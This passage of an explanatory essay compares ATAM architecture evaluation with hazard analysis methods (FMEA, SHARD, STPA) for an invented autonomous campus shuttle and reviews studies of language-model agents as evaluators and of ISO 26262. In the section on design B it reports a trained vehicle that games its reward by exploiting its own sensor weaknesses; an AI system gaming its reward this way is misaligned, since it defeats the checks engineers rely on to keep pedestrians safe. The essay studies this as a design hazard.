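The 18 systems were also not a random sample, because someone had to hire the SEI to evaluate each one, and the system had to be large or complex enough to justify the expense. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that these systems may have had unusually severe risks or advanced technology. Nobody chose them for a study of safety, and the evaluators were not asked to find every hazard. The lack of a safety category is therefore weak evidence about what ATAM can find when people use it to look for hazards, but better evidence that evaluations in ordinary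 practice seldom treated safety as a separate subject.

Bass and colleagues come closest to checking their risk categories against real outcomes when they compare them with 12 causes of software project failure that Robert Charette listed in 2005. Eight of the causes correspond to one or more of the categories. The other four are poor progress reporting, inability to handle complexity, stakeholder politics and commercial pressure. Bass and colleagues conclude that the risk themes have some predictive value for how projects turn out. However, this overlap is not evidence that any of the 18 projects failed, let alone for the reasons the evaluators gave. Project failure is also different from an accident, since the shuttle could be delivered on time and within budget and still hit someone.

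### Experiments on writing scenarios

Much of this depends on writing scenarios. Some researchers have studied this step by measuring the quality of a "scenario profile", the set of scenarios that a person or group produces.

*Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis*, a dissertation on predicting how much work it will take to change a system, reports an experiment in which groups whose members had first prepared individually wrote better profiles than people working alone or groups that had not prepared. A shuttle team could easily apply this by asking the maintenance crew and the campus operator to write down their worries before the workshop.

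Evaluation groups in practice ranged from 2 to 20 people, but there was no empirical evidence on the effect of group size when *The impact of group size on software architecture evaluation* (2007) appeared. Its experiment randomly assigned 165 people to 10 groups of three, 13 groups of five and 10 groups of seven. *Comparing distributed and face-to-face meetings for software architecture evaluation* used 32 teams of three undergraduates. Each team worked both face to face and at a distance, using software for group work. The teams produced significantly better profiles at a distance, which is encouraging for projects that cannot afford to bring every stakeholder to one place.

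These experiments help people organise a workshop, but they do not measure how many hazards a group finds. A profile can score well overall and still lack the one scenario about a standing passenger.

### Language models as evaluators

A language model might propose scenarios that nobody at the workshop had thought of. *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues, 2025) tried this with the coursework of nine groups of students. In each group, five students acted as the ATAM team and a sixth as the customer. The researchers discarded two groups whose scenarios were poor or unclear. They gave the other seven groups' documents to Microsoft Copilot and asked it to identify risks, sensitivity points and tradeoffs, and then to select the best scenarios.

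Copilot flagged more risks than the students in most groups, and it usually listed more tradeoffs. One group reported a single tradeoff, between security and performance, while Copilot listed six. Two of the six involved cost or usability, which the students were told to ignore. Copilot's choice of scenarios differed sharply from the students' in only 4 of 30 comparisons.

Capilla and colleagues conclude that Copilot's results were in most cases better and more accurate, but their evidence mainly shows that its lists were longer. They had no expert evaluation of the same designs for comparison, and they left the severity of the additional risks for a later study. The students' scenarios did not include safety as a quality attribute, so the test provides no direct evidence on hazards.

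In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026) ran a larger test using 18 published ATAM evaluations and 21 published SAAM evaluations. For each one, they separated what the human evaluators knew at the start from what they found. They then set up four agents, which were language models assigned the roles of customer, manager, architect and evaluation team. The agents communicated through a shared file, and a fixed program controlled whose turn it was. The architect could send the manager's scenario back for revision if the design could not possibly satisfy it.

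The agents worked only from the first half of each case. Two of the paper's three authors then rated the results out of 5, using the human findings for comparison. These are their average ratings for the ATAM cases:

| Model | Relevance | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

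Completeness is the most important column for safety because it measures how fully the agents found the critical risks and sensitivity points that appear in the human report. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 3.9, is Claude's rating on the SAAM cases. All three developers have released newer models since, so the ratings may understate what agents can do now.

Kakran and colleagues also report that the agents often prioritized minor matters, such as mismatched software dependencies, over structural problems. A reviewer with little time may never reach a hazard listed below them. But the agents sometimes raised issues that the human evaluators had missed. For a system called Wargame 2000, Claude asked about the time and cost of running realistic missile simulations, which Kakran and colleagues consider a critical concern.

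That example also shows a problem with using human reports as the standard. An agent that reproduced every finding of an evaluation would get full marks for completeness even if the evaluators had overlooked every hazard, and finding a hazard they had missed would not raise its completeness score.

The conditions were also favourable. The agents worked from orderly summaries that the researchers had extracted from academic papers and checked, and they did better on ATAM cases when the summaries included candidate scenarios from the original evaluation. Kakran and colleagues say this is probably a best case. The evaluators of the Battlefield Control System had less orderly material. The difference matters because most of the SEI's risk themes were gaps. An agent that has only a summary can't tell whether the team never made a decision or the summary left it out, whereas a human evaluator can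 ask the architect.

### What an evaluation costs

The argument for using agents is largely about cost. An average ATAM run with Claude, the most expensive of the three models, cost about $0.40 and took just under five minutes. Kakran and colleagues compare this with 3 to 4 person-weeks for a human evaluation, which they price at $5,000 to $10,000. On those figures, the agents are more than ten thousand times cheaper.

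The comparison leaves out work on both sides. The human figure may be too low, since Bass, Clements and Kazman allow 20 to 30 person-days, or four to six working weeks, for the evaluation team alone, not counting the architects' and stakeholders' time. On the agents' side, someone has to prepare the summary and remove the unimportant findings. If this took an architect two days, a three- or four-week human evaluation would still take roughly eight to ten times as much labour. A saving of that size could make evaluation practical for teams that would otherwise skip it. Kakran and colleagues recommend using agents for a first draft, with a human architect responsible for the priorities and the final recommendations.

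They also hope that low costs will let teams evaluate an architecture continuously. The shuttle's team could run the agents again whenever it moved a sensor or added a component. But rerunning them after retraining the detector would reveal nothing new unless the team also supplied updated test results.

### An adaptation for machine learning

*A quantitative framework for evaluating architectural patterns in ML systems* (Emanuilov and Dimov, 2025) proposes an evaluation method designed for systems with learned components. The method builds on ATAM and SAAM and replaces much of the judgement with measurement. Its six measures cover scalability and performance, but not the errors that learned components make. They include the number of simultaneous requests a system can handle, the median response time and the ease of adding more computers.

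They measure a system, change its architecture and measure it again. In one experiment they split a single image-processing application into six services. Its overall scalability score rose from 1.62 to 6.97, while its performance score stayed the same. Both versions handled 256 simultaneous requests. Almost all the improvement came from the measures of the time, cost and difficulty of adding capacity. They scored difficulty by judgement on a scale from 1 to 3.

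In a second experiment, Emanuilov and Dimov removed the less important connections from their neural networks and optimised the networks for the processors they used. The median response time fell by about a quarter, and both overall scores improved. They acknowledge that removing connections may slightly reduce accuracy, which their measures do not capture. The same change could make the shuttle's detector respond sooner but miss more pedestrians, and the overall scores would still improve. To use the method for the shuttle, the team would have to add at least two measures, one for missed pedestrians and one for needless hard stops.

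### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares the hazards that an ATAM evaluation found with those later observed in the same system, so they give no figure for the share of hazards that the method finds in systems with or without learned components.

The share of hazards that an evaluation finds would be difficult to measure even with good records. Suppose the shuttle's evaluators find seven hazards, and the team removes four of them by changing the design. In the first two years of operation, the operator observes the other three and two that nobody had predicted. Counting only the observed hazards, the evaluation found three out of five, or 60%. If the four that the team removed were real, the correct figure is seven out of nine, or 78%. It could also be much lower, because other hazards that nobody predicted may be too rare to appear within two years.

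Researchers could avoid part of this problem by giving several teams the original design of a system that later had an accident, choosing a case that investigators have already explained. With the Mars Polar Lander, for example, the researchers would record how many teams asked what signal the leg sensors would give when the legs unfolded. The teams would have to be unfamiliar with the case, which would be hard to guarantee if they included a language model trained on accident reports.

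## What does hazard analysis add to an architecture evaluation?

An ATAM team would examine the signal from the Mars Polar Lander's legs only if someone at the workshop thought of it. Hazard analysis depends less on what people happen to think of, because analysts ask the same questions about every part, connection or command in a design, including those nobody is worried about. The analysis can start from the parts, as in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA); from what passes between them, as in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP); or from the losses to be prevented, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

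### Starting from the parts

In an FMEA, analysts take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail and trace each failure to its effect on the whole system. They usually rate how severe the effect is, how likely the failure is and how likely someone is to notice it in time. For the shuttle's brake controller, one entry might be "pressure too low, so the shuttle takes longer to stop". An entry for the camera might be "mud on the lens, so the detector receives blurred images and the shuttle stops late or not at all".

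FMEA is an established standard in the car industry, but it suits hardware better than software. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, describes the current version of FMEA as limited for risks that software causes. It adds that, in practice, analysts can miss risks by overlooking operating conditions or interfaces. Engineers know roughly how often a brake valve sticks or leaks. The shuttle's tracker does not wear out, and it is working as specified when it ignores a pedestrian for half a second. An analyst who asks only how the tracker can fail will therefore miss that delay.

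### Starting from the flows

HAZOP dates from the 1960s. A team applies a list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to each flow in a system. For each word, the team asks what the deviation would look like, what could cause it and what would follow. "Reverse" makes sense for liquid in a pipe but hardly for a message between two programs, so SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for software, has its own five guide words. The table shows them applied to the data that the shuttle's tracker sends to its planner.

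| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A person is in the path, but the planner receives no track | The shuttle does not brake |
| Commission | The planner receives a track of a person who is not there | A needless hard stop |
| Early | The tracker reports a person after a single image | A needless hard stop if the detection was false |
| Late | The track arrives too late for the shuttle to stop in time | The shuttle stops too close to the person, or hits her |
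| Value | The track places the person 1 m further away than she is | The shuttle stops too close |

The word "late" leads the analyst to the half-second delay even though no part has failed. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) list the same five words and suggest that learned functions may need more, which they leave to future work. One candidate might be "overconfident", for a network that reports a wrong answer with high certainty.

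### Starting from the losses

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA as four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for unsafe commands, and ask what could cause them. One line of the analysis for shuttle design A might read as follows:

The loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is that the shuttle is closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance. Analysts invert the hazard to get a first constraint, that the shuttle must always be able to stop before it reaches anyone in its path.

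Next, they redraw the architecture as a loop.

```
planner -- brake / release --> brake controller --> shuttle on the road
   ^                                                        |
   |                                                        v
   +------- tracker <------- detector <------- camera <-----+
```

Commands run along the top, and information about the road comes back along the bottom. The planner relies only on this information, so it can issue a dangerous command whenever the information differs from what is on the road.

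In the third step, the analysts put four questions to each command. These are possible answers for braking:

| Could it be dangerous if the command is ... | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| not given? | The planner does not brake for a person in the path |
| given? | The planner brakes hard for nobody while passengers are standing |
| given too early or too late? | The planner brakes when the person is already too close |
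| stopped too soon or kept up too long? | The planner releases the brakes while the person is still in front |

A team that has already worried about missed pedestrians and false alarms would probably think of the first three answers without STPA. The team could easily overlook the release of the brakes, because the shuttle has already stopped in time and the danger seems to be over.

The fourth step is to ask why the planner might release the brakes with someone in front. Suppose the shuttle stops 2 m short of a pedestrian, and she crouches to pick up her phone. The camera sits near the roof and does not cover the ground just ahead of the bumper, so she disappears from the images. After ten images without a detection, the tracker deletes her track. Its designers intended this, because otherwise the shuttle might wait forever for people who have gone. With no track in the way, the planner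 releases the brakes, and the shuttle accelerates at 1 m/s² and reaches her two seconds later.

Every part has met its specification. The detector only has to find visible pedestrians, and this pedestrian is not visible. An FMEA would probably miss this case because it starts from failures, and no part has failed. A HAZOP team could find it under "omission" if they remembered to consider a stationary shuttle as well as a moving one.

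The resulting design constraint is that once the shuttle has stopped for a person, it must not move again until a sensor or a human has confirmed that the space in front is empty. Losing track of the person does not count as confirmation. Nothing in design A can provide this confirmation, so the engineers have to add a part or a connection and then repeat the analysis on the new loop. STPA led to the question about releasing the brakes, but someone still had to come up with the dropped phone scenario.

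### How a learned component can contribute without failing

The same difficulty arises with a learned component, because its output can meet its specification and still be dangerous. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore examines how a component's output can put the system in a hazardous state, whether or not the component has failed.

They compare an output's error with three limits: the limit for calling the output accurate, the error that the requirements allow, and the safety threshold, beyond which the error can put the system in a hazardous state. Suppose the shuttle's detector also estimates how far away a pedestrian is. The team calls an estimate accurate if it is within 0.2 m and accepts anything within 0.5 m, but the braking calculation allows for an overestimate of only 0.3 m. An estimate that is 0.4 m too long then meets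 the requirements but is unsafe, while one that is 0.6 m too short violates them but only makes the shuttle stop earlier. If the braking calculation allowed for an overestimate of only 0.1 m, even some accurate estimates would be unsafe.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish between expected performance, which matches what the team anticipated and saw when validating the component, and unexpected performance, which appears only in operation. The two distinctions give four hazard contribution modes.

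| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but roadworkers have taken that marking out of use | The detector correctly outlines a woman but not the pram she is pushing, because nobody labelled prams in the training images |
| Expected with error | The network places the edge of the lane too far away because its developers did not allow for errors in the sensors | The detector misses one image in ten, as it did in testing, and the tracker has to restart its count |
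| Unexpected and accurate | A collision-avoidance network banks an aircraft left, which earned it the most reward in training, when the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | On graduation day the detector correctly marks 60 people at once, and the tracker cannot keep up |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | The detector misses someone behind a large umbrella |

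Whether a mode is expected affects where engineers should look for a remedy. For expected modes, Smith and colleagues mainly suggest prevention, such as adding the known dangerous conditions to the training data, penalising unsafe errors more heavily during training, and testing for them specifically. The shuttle's team, for example, could solve the pram problem by labelling prams. The team cannot label what it has not thought of, so unexpected modes depend more on protection built into the architecture, such as a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the learned component's output during operation and can override it.

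What counts as unexpected depends on the team as much as on the network. A team that has read the 2020 paper can hardly call a pedestrian in dark clothing unexpected. The four modes therefore work better as prompts than as categories early in a design, before any validation. Smith and colleagues call them a guide to thinking and do not claim that they are complete. They recommend using the modes alongside FMEA. Their analysis leaves out interactions between components, but the missed image in the shuttle is dangerous largely because of how it interacts with the tracker.

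### Why practitioners seldom do it

According to Hong and colleagues, developers of products with learned components seldom do a hazard analysis unless they work in a traditional safety-critical field such as aviation. The analysis takes a lot of time and paperwork, which makes it hard to fit into frequent releases, and the people responsible for the product often have no training in safety engineering. They also cite interview studies which found that practitioners would need more incentives, resources and management support.

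They propose to let a language model do much of the listing while people make the decisions. They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which they chose because it seems harmless. They also widened the analysis beyond physical harm to include people affected indirectly and losses such as inaccurate information or higher costs.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders | 20 |
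| Losses | 145 |
| Hazards as first listed | 1,159 |
| Hazards after merging similar ones | 50 |
| Hazards for which they went on to choose controls | 3 |

The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. It also helped propose 10 to 15 controls per hazard, so someone would have to judge 500 to 750 proposals to cover all 50 hazards. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support and that developers still have to assess severity and relevance.

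Their selection shows how much depends on that judgement. The three hazards they pursued were poor personalisation, the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They had also found that the chatbot might recommend trails during hazardous conditions, which seems far more likely to injure someone, but they designed no controls for it. The missing dashboard is a missing remedy rather than a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense, and an analyst who lists it as a hazard has already chosen the solution.

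The later steps were more convincing. Hong and colleagues had added the dashboard to their design, but when they examined how people would use it, they found that nothing ensured an operator would check it regularly or keep paying attention after many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for tracking down and eliminating false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. Their position paper shows, through one example, that the process can produce useful ideas. They do not compare the results with a safety engineer's analysis or with harms that users of the chatbot experienced.

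### A case from medicine

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system more like the shuttle, because it moves and can hurt people. MammoBot is a prototype with two robot arms that hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. A thermal camera provides data for working out the patient's posture, and sensors in the robot's wrists measure the force on her body.

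The researchers worked with radiographers, robot engineers and people with experience of limited mobility to draw the procedure as a workflow with eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then applied the five SHARD guide words to each step and decision, leaving out words that made no sense for a particular decision. This meant up to 40 questions for the main steps alone. For each deviation, they recorded causes, effects, existing protection and a hazard level, with "annoyance" as the lowest.

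Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA to analyse the radiographer and the patient as separate sources of unsafe control actions. A radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable, or approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins. A patient might move away before the robot has returned to its rest position. They found that many of the hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misreading the system's state, without any component failing.

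These findings changed the requirements. Originally, MammoBot had to respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. Under the revised requirement, a command takes effect only once the system has started up properly, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies from then on. A new requirement gives the patient time to settle after each change of posture.

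Stefanakos and colleagues mention that people often regard STPA as finding all the causes that older reliability methods find, and others besides. Their case cannot test this because they did not use both methods to look for the same hazards. They used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for human actions.

The new settling period also has drawbacks. The longer it is, the longer a patient with little strength has to hold an uncomfortable position, and the fewer people the clinic sees in a day. But if it is too short, the X-ray may start while the patient is still moving. Analysts using SHARD can record the discomfort and delay as hazards or annoyances, but the method has no step for weighing them against the risk of movement to decide how long the period should be. In ATAM's terms, the length of the period is a tradeoff point.

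### What ATAM weighs

Hazard analysis produces constraints, and each constraint trades off against other things people want from the system. ATAM is the better method for examining these trade-offs because its participants rank safety scenarios alongside scenarios about speed, cost or ease of change.

The ranking is also ATAM's weakness for safety, because the architect may never see a hazard that receives few votes. Analysts using STPA have to consider every command in the loop, however unlikely the danger seems, but they may end up with far more findings than anyone can deal with, as happened with the hiking chatbot. Hong and colleagues came close to building a utility tree when they listed what 20 kinds of stakeholder valued, including low costs and easy maintenance. They lacked ATAM's ratings of importance and difficulty, which might have kept the list of hazards from growing to 1,159.

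VDA lists ATAM among 15 methods of risk analysis for vehicle software, alongside FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, and advises that combining methods is often best. It considers an ATAM evaluation complete when the team has evaluated the priority attributes, identified the central risks and tradeoffs, and reached a consensus with the stakeholders. Consensus is a reasonable stopping point when deciding how much speed to give up for easier maintenance, but it is weaker evidence that no serious hazard remains, because everyone present may have overlooked the same one.

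VDA also criticises ATAM for offering no quantitative evaluation and no plan of action. The second criticism is fair, since Kazman and colleagues leave remedies outside the method. The first is too strong, because the evaluators of the Battlefield Control System calculated that a backup would need 216 seconds to take over. However, ATAM does not require such calculations, and it does not include an estimate of how likely a harm is.

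Another of VDA's 15 methods, common cause analysis, looks for single events that could disable several supposedly independent functions. Analysts map what the functions share and ask, for instance, what would happen if the main power supply failed or a shared sensor delivered faulty data. On the shuttle, they would find the muddy panel in front of both the camera and the radar. An evaluator might ask the same question under availability in ATAM, but ATAM's nine steps don't require it.

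### From hazards to quality scenarios

The two kinds of method can be combined if the hazard analysis comes first and supplies scenarios for the evaluation. The SEI itself developed most of the link between them. *Architecture-Led Safety Process* (Feiler, Delange and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure in which engineers search for hazards as they develop the architecture, starting with the whole system and repeating the search for each layer of parts.

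Their example is the computer that controls the fuel flow of an aircraft engine. They begin with hazards for the whole engine, such as no thrust, too much thrust, thrust that comes too slowly, or an engine that will not shut down. They turn these into safety requirements, for example that the engine must deliver the commanded thrust within a set time.

Feiler and colleagues then examine the connections in the design, including those between the cockpit, the autopilot and the engine. For each connection they ask whether data could be missing, wrong or late, and whether two recipients could receive different versions. They find that the last could happen with the fan speed, which the engine reports to both the pilot's instruments and the autopilot. The pilot and autopilot may then act on different information. They derive a requirement to handle such disagreements and suggest looking for the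 same weakness in the rest of the design. At a lower level, they find that a short circuit in a data connection could disable the attached processor, so they require electrical isolation.

The resulting architecture has two parallel control channels. Each checks itself, and another component compares their outputs and selects which to use. Two identical channels protect well against a broken computer but would protect much less well against the errors of a learned component, because two copies of the same network make the same mistake when given the same image.

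Feiler and colleagues present the engine as an illustration, not a full safety assessment, and noted in 2016 that the aircraft safety industry had yet to evaluate the approach extensively. Their example also doesn't produce a testable quality scenario, because the requirement for prompt thrust leaves the response time blank ("in xxx seconds"). Choosing that time involves tradeoffs, since a faster response may require a more expensive or less robust design.

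Most of a quality scenario can come directly from STPA. The story of how the loss happens provides the source, the stimulus and the environment. The control loop provides the artifact, and the constraint provides the response. Only the response measure is new. For the woman with the phone, the scenario might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | a pedestrian |
| Stimulus | she crouches 2 m ahead and disappears from the camera images |
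| Environment | the shuttle has just stopped for her |
| Artifact | everything from the sensors to the brakes |
| Response | the shuttle stays still until she has left its path |
| Response measure | it never moves off too soon in 300 staged trials, and it moves off within 5 seconds of the path becoming clear in 95 cases out of 100 |

If the shuttle passes all 300 trials, the team can be 95% confident that it would move off too soon in fewer than 1 in 100 cases like those staged. The scenario also needs the 5-second time limit, because a shuttle that never moved again would satisfy the safety constraint.

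The scenario can now enter the utility tree with the others. A team would be wise to reserve time for scenarios that come from severe hazards, even if they receive few votes. Otherwise the vote could eliminate the cases the hazard analysis was meant to contribute.

### Evidence as part of the choice

Several architectures may satisfy the same scenario on paper. Fenn and colleagues mention ATAM as one way to choose between them. They add that architectures differ in how easily engineers can produce evidence that the safety requirements have been met, a consideration the shuttle's utility tree lacked.

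In civil aviation, the amount of evidence a function needs depends on its development assurance level, which ranges from A, the strictest, to E. Fenn and colleagues examine the arrangements aviation engineers already use and ask what happens when the main function is learned.

| Arrangement | How it works | Difficulty when the main function is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The function works alone | It has to meet the whole safety requirement, and there is no widely accepted way to determine its failure rate |
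| Monitor | A second component checks the function and can disconnect it | Engineers have to specify what counts as a safe output |
| Backup | A second component takes over when the main one reports a failure | The learned function may not detect its own errors |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor switches to a trusted alternative when it detects danger | The monitor has to detect every relevant failure |

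Shuttle design B is a single channel. Fenn and colleagues think this might be acceptable where safety requirements are minimal, but is unlikely to be acceptable where they are stricter.

Runtime assurance looks more promising because engineers can concentrate the strictest evidence on the simpler parts. If the whole system needs level A, the monitor, the switch and the trusted alternative must reach level A, but current practice would allow level C for the learned function they protect. This is allowed only if the function really reaches level C, the monitor correctly detects all the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the function can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues believe engineers could meet the last condition in principle, but doubt whether the first two are feasible for learned functions.

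The shuttle's radar channel uses a fixed rule that is much easier to verify than a neural network, but it missed 1 pedestrian in 100 in the earlier example. On a strict reading of the aviation conditions, the team could not use it to justify weaker evidence for the detector. A more capable monitor might miss fewer people, but it could be as hard to verify as the detector. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are learned components too.

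Strong evidence can also concern the wrong hazard. One of the reviewed techniques enlarges the box that a detector draws around each object, with a mathematical proof that the larger box always contains the whole object. The guarantee applies only to objects the detector has found, so it does not cover a missed pedestrian, which is the failure that matters most for the shuttle.

Another design in their review, for collision avoidance between unmanned aircraft, uses neural networks for most situations and a conventional lookup table for those where the networks perform poorly. Each part is solely responsible for its share of the situations, so both need evidence at least as strong as the complete function would need, even though the table resembles a safety backup. The main reason to choose this design is that the networks need less memory and power than a table covering every situation, which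 an evaluation of safety alone would not measure.

The same comparison can help the shuttle's team decide how to protect the crouching pedestrian. Suppose the engineers have three proposals for what a stationary shuttle should do when a track disappears. It could wait 60 seconds, ask a remote operator for permission to continue, or keep the brakes on while a new short-range sensor in the bumper detects anything in front.

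| | Wait 60 seconds | Remote operator | Short-range sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She crouches for 20 seconds | The shuttle stays still | Depends on what the operator can see | The shuttle stays still if the sensor detects her |
| She has fainted and lies there for 5 minutes | The shuttle moves off after one minute | Depends on what the operator can see | The shuttle stays still if the sensor detects her |
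| She has already walked away | 60-second delay | About 15 seconds' delay | Less than 1 second's delay |
| Evidence needed | How long people may stay out of sight | How reliably operators notice a person | Whether the sensor detects people everywhere in front of the bumper |

The fixed wait needs no new hardware, but it misses the 5-second target and endangers anyone who stays down longer than a minute. The operator would need a second camera, because the roof camera would give her the same blind area as the detector. The team would also have to show that she still looks carefully after approving hundreds of empty roads.

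The sensor is the easiest of the three to test. Engineers can place dummies of different sizes at every point on a grid in front of a parked shuttle and record which ones it detects. They can do this before training the detector, and the results remain valid after the detector is retrained, as long as the sensor and its rule stay the same. Wet leaves on the bumper might still keep the shuttle from moving, so the sensor's sensitivity is another tradeoff point, between protecting a person on the ground and getting passengers to their stop.

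## What is lost when a system has no modules to inspect?

Engineers could test the sensor in the shuttle's bumper before anyone trained the detector because the sensor is a separate part with one job. Design B has few such parts, because one network does almost everything between the camera and the brakes. Reviewers will probably find fewer of the hazards in a design like this, and how many fewer depends on what they need from a module to evaluate a system.

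### Four premises

The case for modules rests on four premises about what an architecture evaluation needs:

1. Each part has a stated responsibility, so reviewers can follow a scenario from one part to the next.
2. The parts meet at interfaces where someone can recognise a wrong output.
3. Engineers can set the design's parameters and work out roughly what a change would do.
4. Boundaries contain faults, so trouble in one part reaches the others only through the interfaces.

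Design A satisfies all four reasonably well, even though its detector is learned. Design B does worse on each, but not equally badly.

For the pedestrian who steps out 8 m ahead, the architect can divide the available 0.75 seconds among the parts of design A, and evaluators soon notice that the tracker uses most of that time. In design B, she can only set a limit for the whole network. If the network and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the network has to order a full stop by the fifth image. Reviewers can derive this useful requirement from the diagram, but they have nothing to compare it with, because nobody chose how many images the network should wait for. If training produces a delay like the tracker's, the team will discover it only by testing the finished network.

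Wrong outputs are also harder to recognise in Design B. With a separate detector, anyone can compare its marks with the image and see that it missed someone. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, also suggest a simple automatic check. If pedestrians are always less than 9 feet tall, the system can discard any "pedestrian" taller than that. This check can't be applied to Design B because it never outputs a pedestrian. It outputs steering and braking, and several values of these may be acceptable at once. A command not to brake could be a mistake or the start of a safe swerve. Engineers can still block commands that are wrong in any situation, such as moving off while the bumper sensor detects an object, but this catches only the crudest errors.

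The third premise concerns parameters such as the number of images the tracker waits for. Design B has parameters too, but they belong to the training process. A team that trains the network by scoring its driving might deduct 10 points for stopping too close to a person and 1 point for a needless hard stop. The ratio between the two penalties is a tradeoff point in ATAM's sense. An evaluator can guess that raising the first penalty will cause more needless stops, but she cannot calculate how many more. The network may also improve its score in a way nobody wanted. Salay and colleagues mention a vehicle that avoids the penalty for driving too close to other cars by exploiting weaknesses in its own sensors, so that the short distance never registers.

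The fourth premise matters most when something changes. Suppose the team retrains design A's detector to recognise people behind umbrellas. It has to test the detector and the whole shuttle again, but its separate tests of the planner and brakes remain valid. Retraining design B to do the same could change how the shuttle behaves at every crossing, so the team has to repeat every test of the network. According to Salay and colleagues, training can produce a different result even from the same data, which makes earlier safety assessments difficult to reuse. Design B does keep one boundary, around the network as a whole, so the radar channel can still apply the brakes whatever the network does.

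### What happens to the nine steps

An ATAM team could still hold its workshop for design B.

| ATAM step | Effect in design B |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Present the method and the business drivers | No change |
| 3. Present the architecture | The architect can describe the sensors, brakes and training data, but not how the network divides up the work |
| 4. Identify the approaches | Only those outside the network, such as the radar backup |
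| 5. Build the utility tree | Still works, but the difficulty ratings are mostly guesses |
| 6 and 8. Analyse the approaches | The trace enters the network at the camera and comes out at the brakes, with nothing to question in between |
| 7. Brainstorm scenarios | No change |
| 9. Present the results | Plenty of scenarios, but few sensitivity points |

Steps 6 and 8, which produce most of the findings, lose the most value. The scenarios are still useful as a list of tests, but the team can't run those tests until it has collected the data and trained the network.

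### What reviewers can still see

Several of the shuttle's hazards are the same with or without modules. At 30 km/h it cannot stop within 8 m. Mud on the panel shared by the camera and the radar blocks both. Someone still has to decide whether the radar can override the camera side, and what a remote operator should do when the shuttle will not move.

Reviewers can even find the hazard of the crouching pedestrian, who drops below the roof camera's view after the shuttle has stopped for her, just by asking whether the network receives earlier images or only the current one. If it receives only the current one, training cannot prevent the accident, because the road looks equally empty whether she has crouched down or walked away. If it also receives earlier images, training could produce a network that waits, provided the training data includes people who disappear this way.

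The training data therefore takes over some of the diagram's role. A team can list what the data must contain before collecting any, and reviewers can compare that list with the workshop scenarios. Salay and colleagues point out that dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative data set may contain too few of them. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that an end-to-end system can, in some cases, need exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture.

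Without modules to inspect, analysts mainly lose sight of hazards that arise between parts. Two examples are the half-second the tracker takes to accept a detection and the graduation crowd of 60 people, which the detector marks correctly but the tracker cannot follow. Design B has no tracker to overload, but the number of people it can respond to may still be limited, and nothing in its diagram would prompt an analyst to check. Because the shuttle is invented, this example can't show what share of real hazards would be missed.

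### Three kinds of system

Only some systems with neural networks lack the structure that an evaluation needs, though people sometimes call any such system a black box.

Design A is a modular system with a learned detector. The detector has a specific function, an interface and other modules around it that can compensate for its errors, although nobody can read its behaviour from its internal numbers. The methods described so far still apply, except that engineers have to estimate or measure the detector's error rate.

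Design B is a single learned policy, a network that maps observations to actions, surrounded by conventional sensors, brakes and backups. Reviewers can examine the conventional parts but not how work is divided within the policy.

A third kind of system puts together its own workflow while it runs, as agents built on general-purpose models do. Suppose the campus gives a language model the remote operator's job. When a shuttle stops, the model can open camera feeds, look up maintenance records or message staff, and it decides which to do and in what order. The tools, with their stated functions and interfaces, exist before the system runs, but the connections between them do not. After an incident, engineers can draw a diagram of what happened, but the next incident may produce a different one.

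### What the safety standards assume

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The standard assumes that engineers specify what the software must do, break this down into an architecture and then into small units, and verify each level against the one above.

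Salay and colleagues examined how well the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 fitted machine learning. The standard's software part specifies 75 development techniques, 34 of them for individual units. About 40% of the unit techniques do not apply to a learned component. For example, one forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, but a trained network has no such variable names. Other techniques, such as testing with values at the edge of the permitted range, carry over unchanged.

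These results depend on the assumption that engineers use machine learning only inside units and program the connections between them. Salay and colleagues argue that the unit level "no longer exists" in an end-to-end system. Even if researchers could identify parts of a network with distinct functions, those parts would have emerged from training, so retraining on slightly different data could change them arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level.

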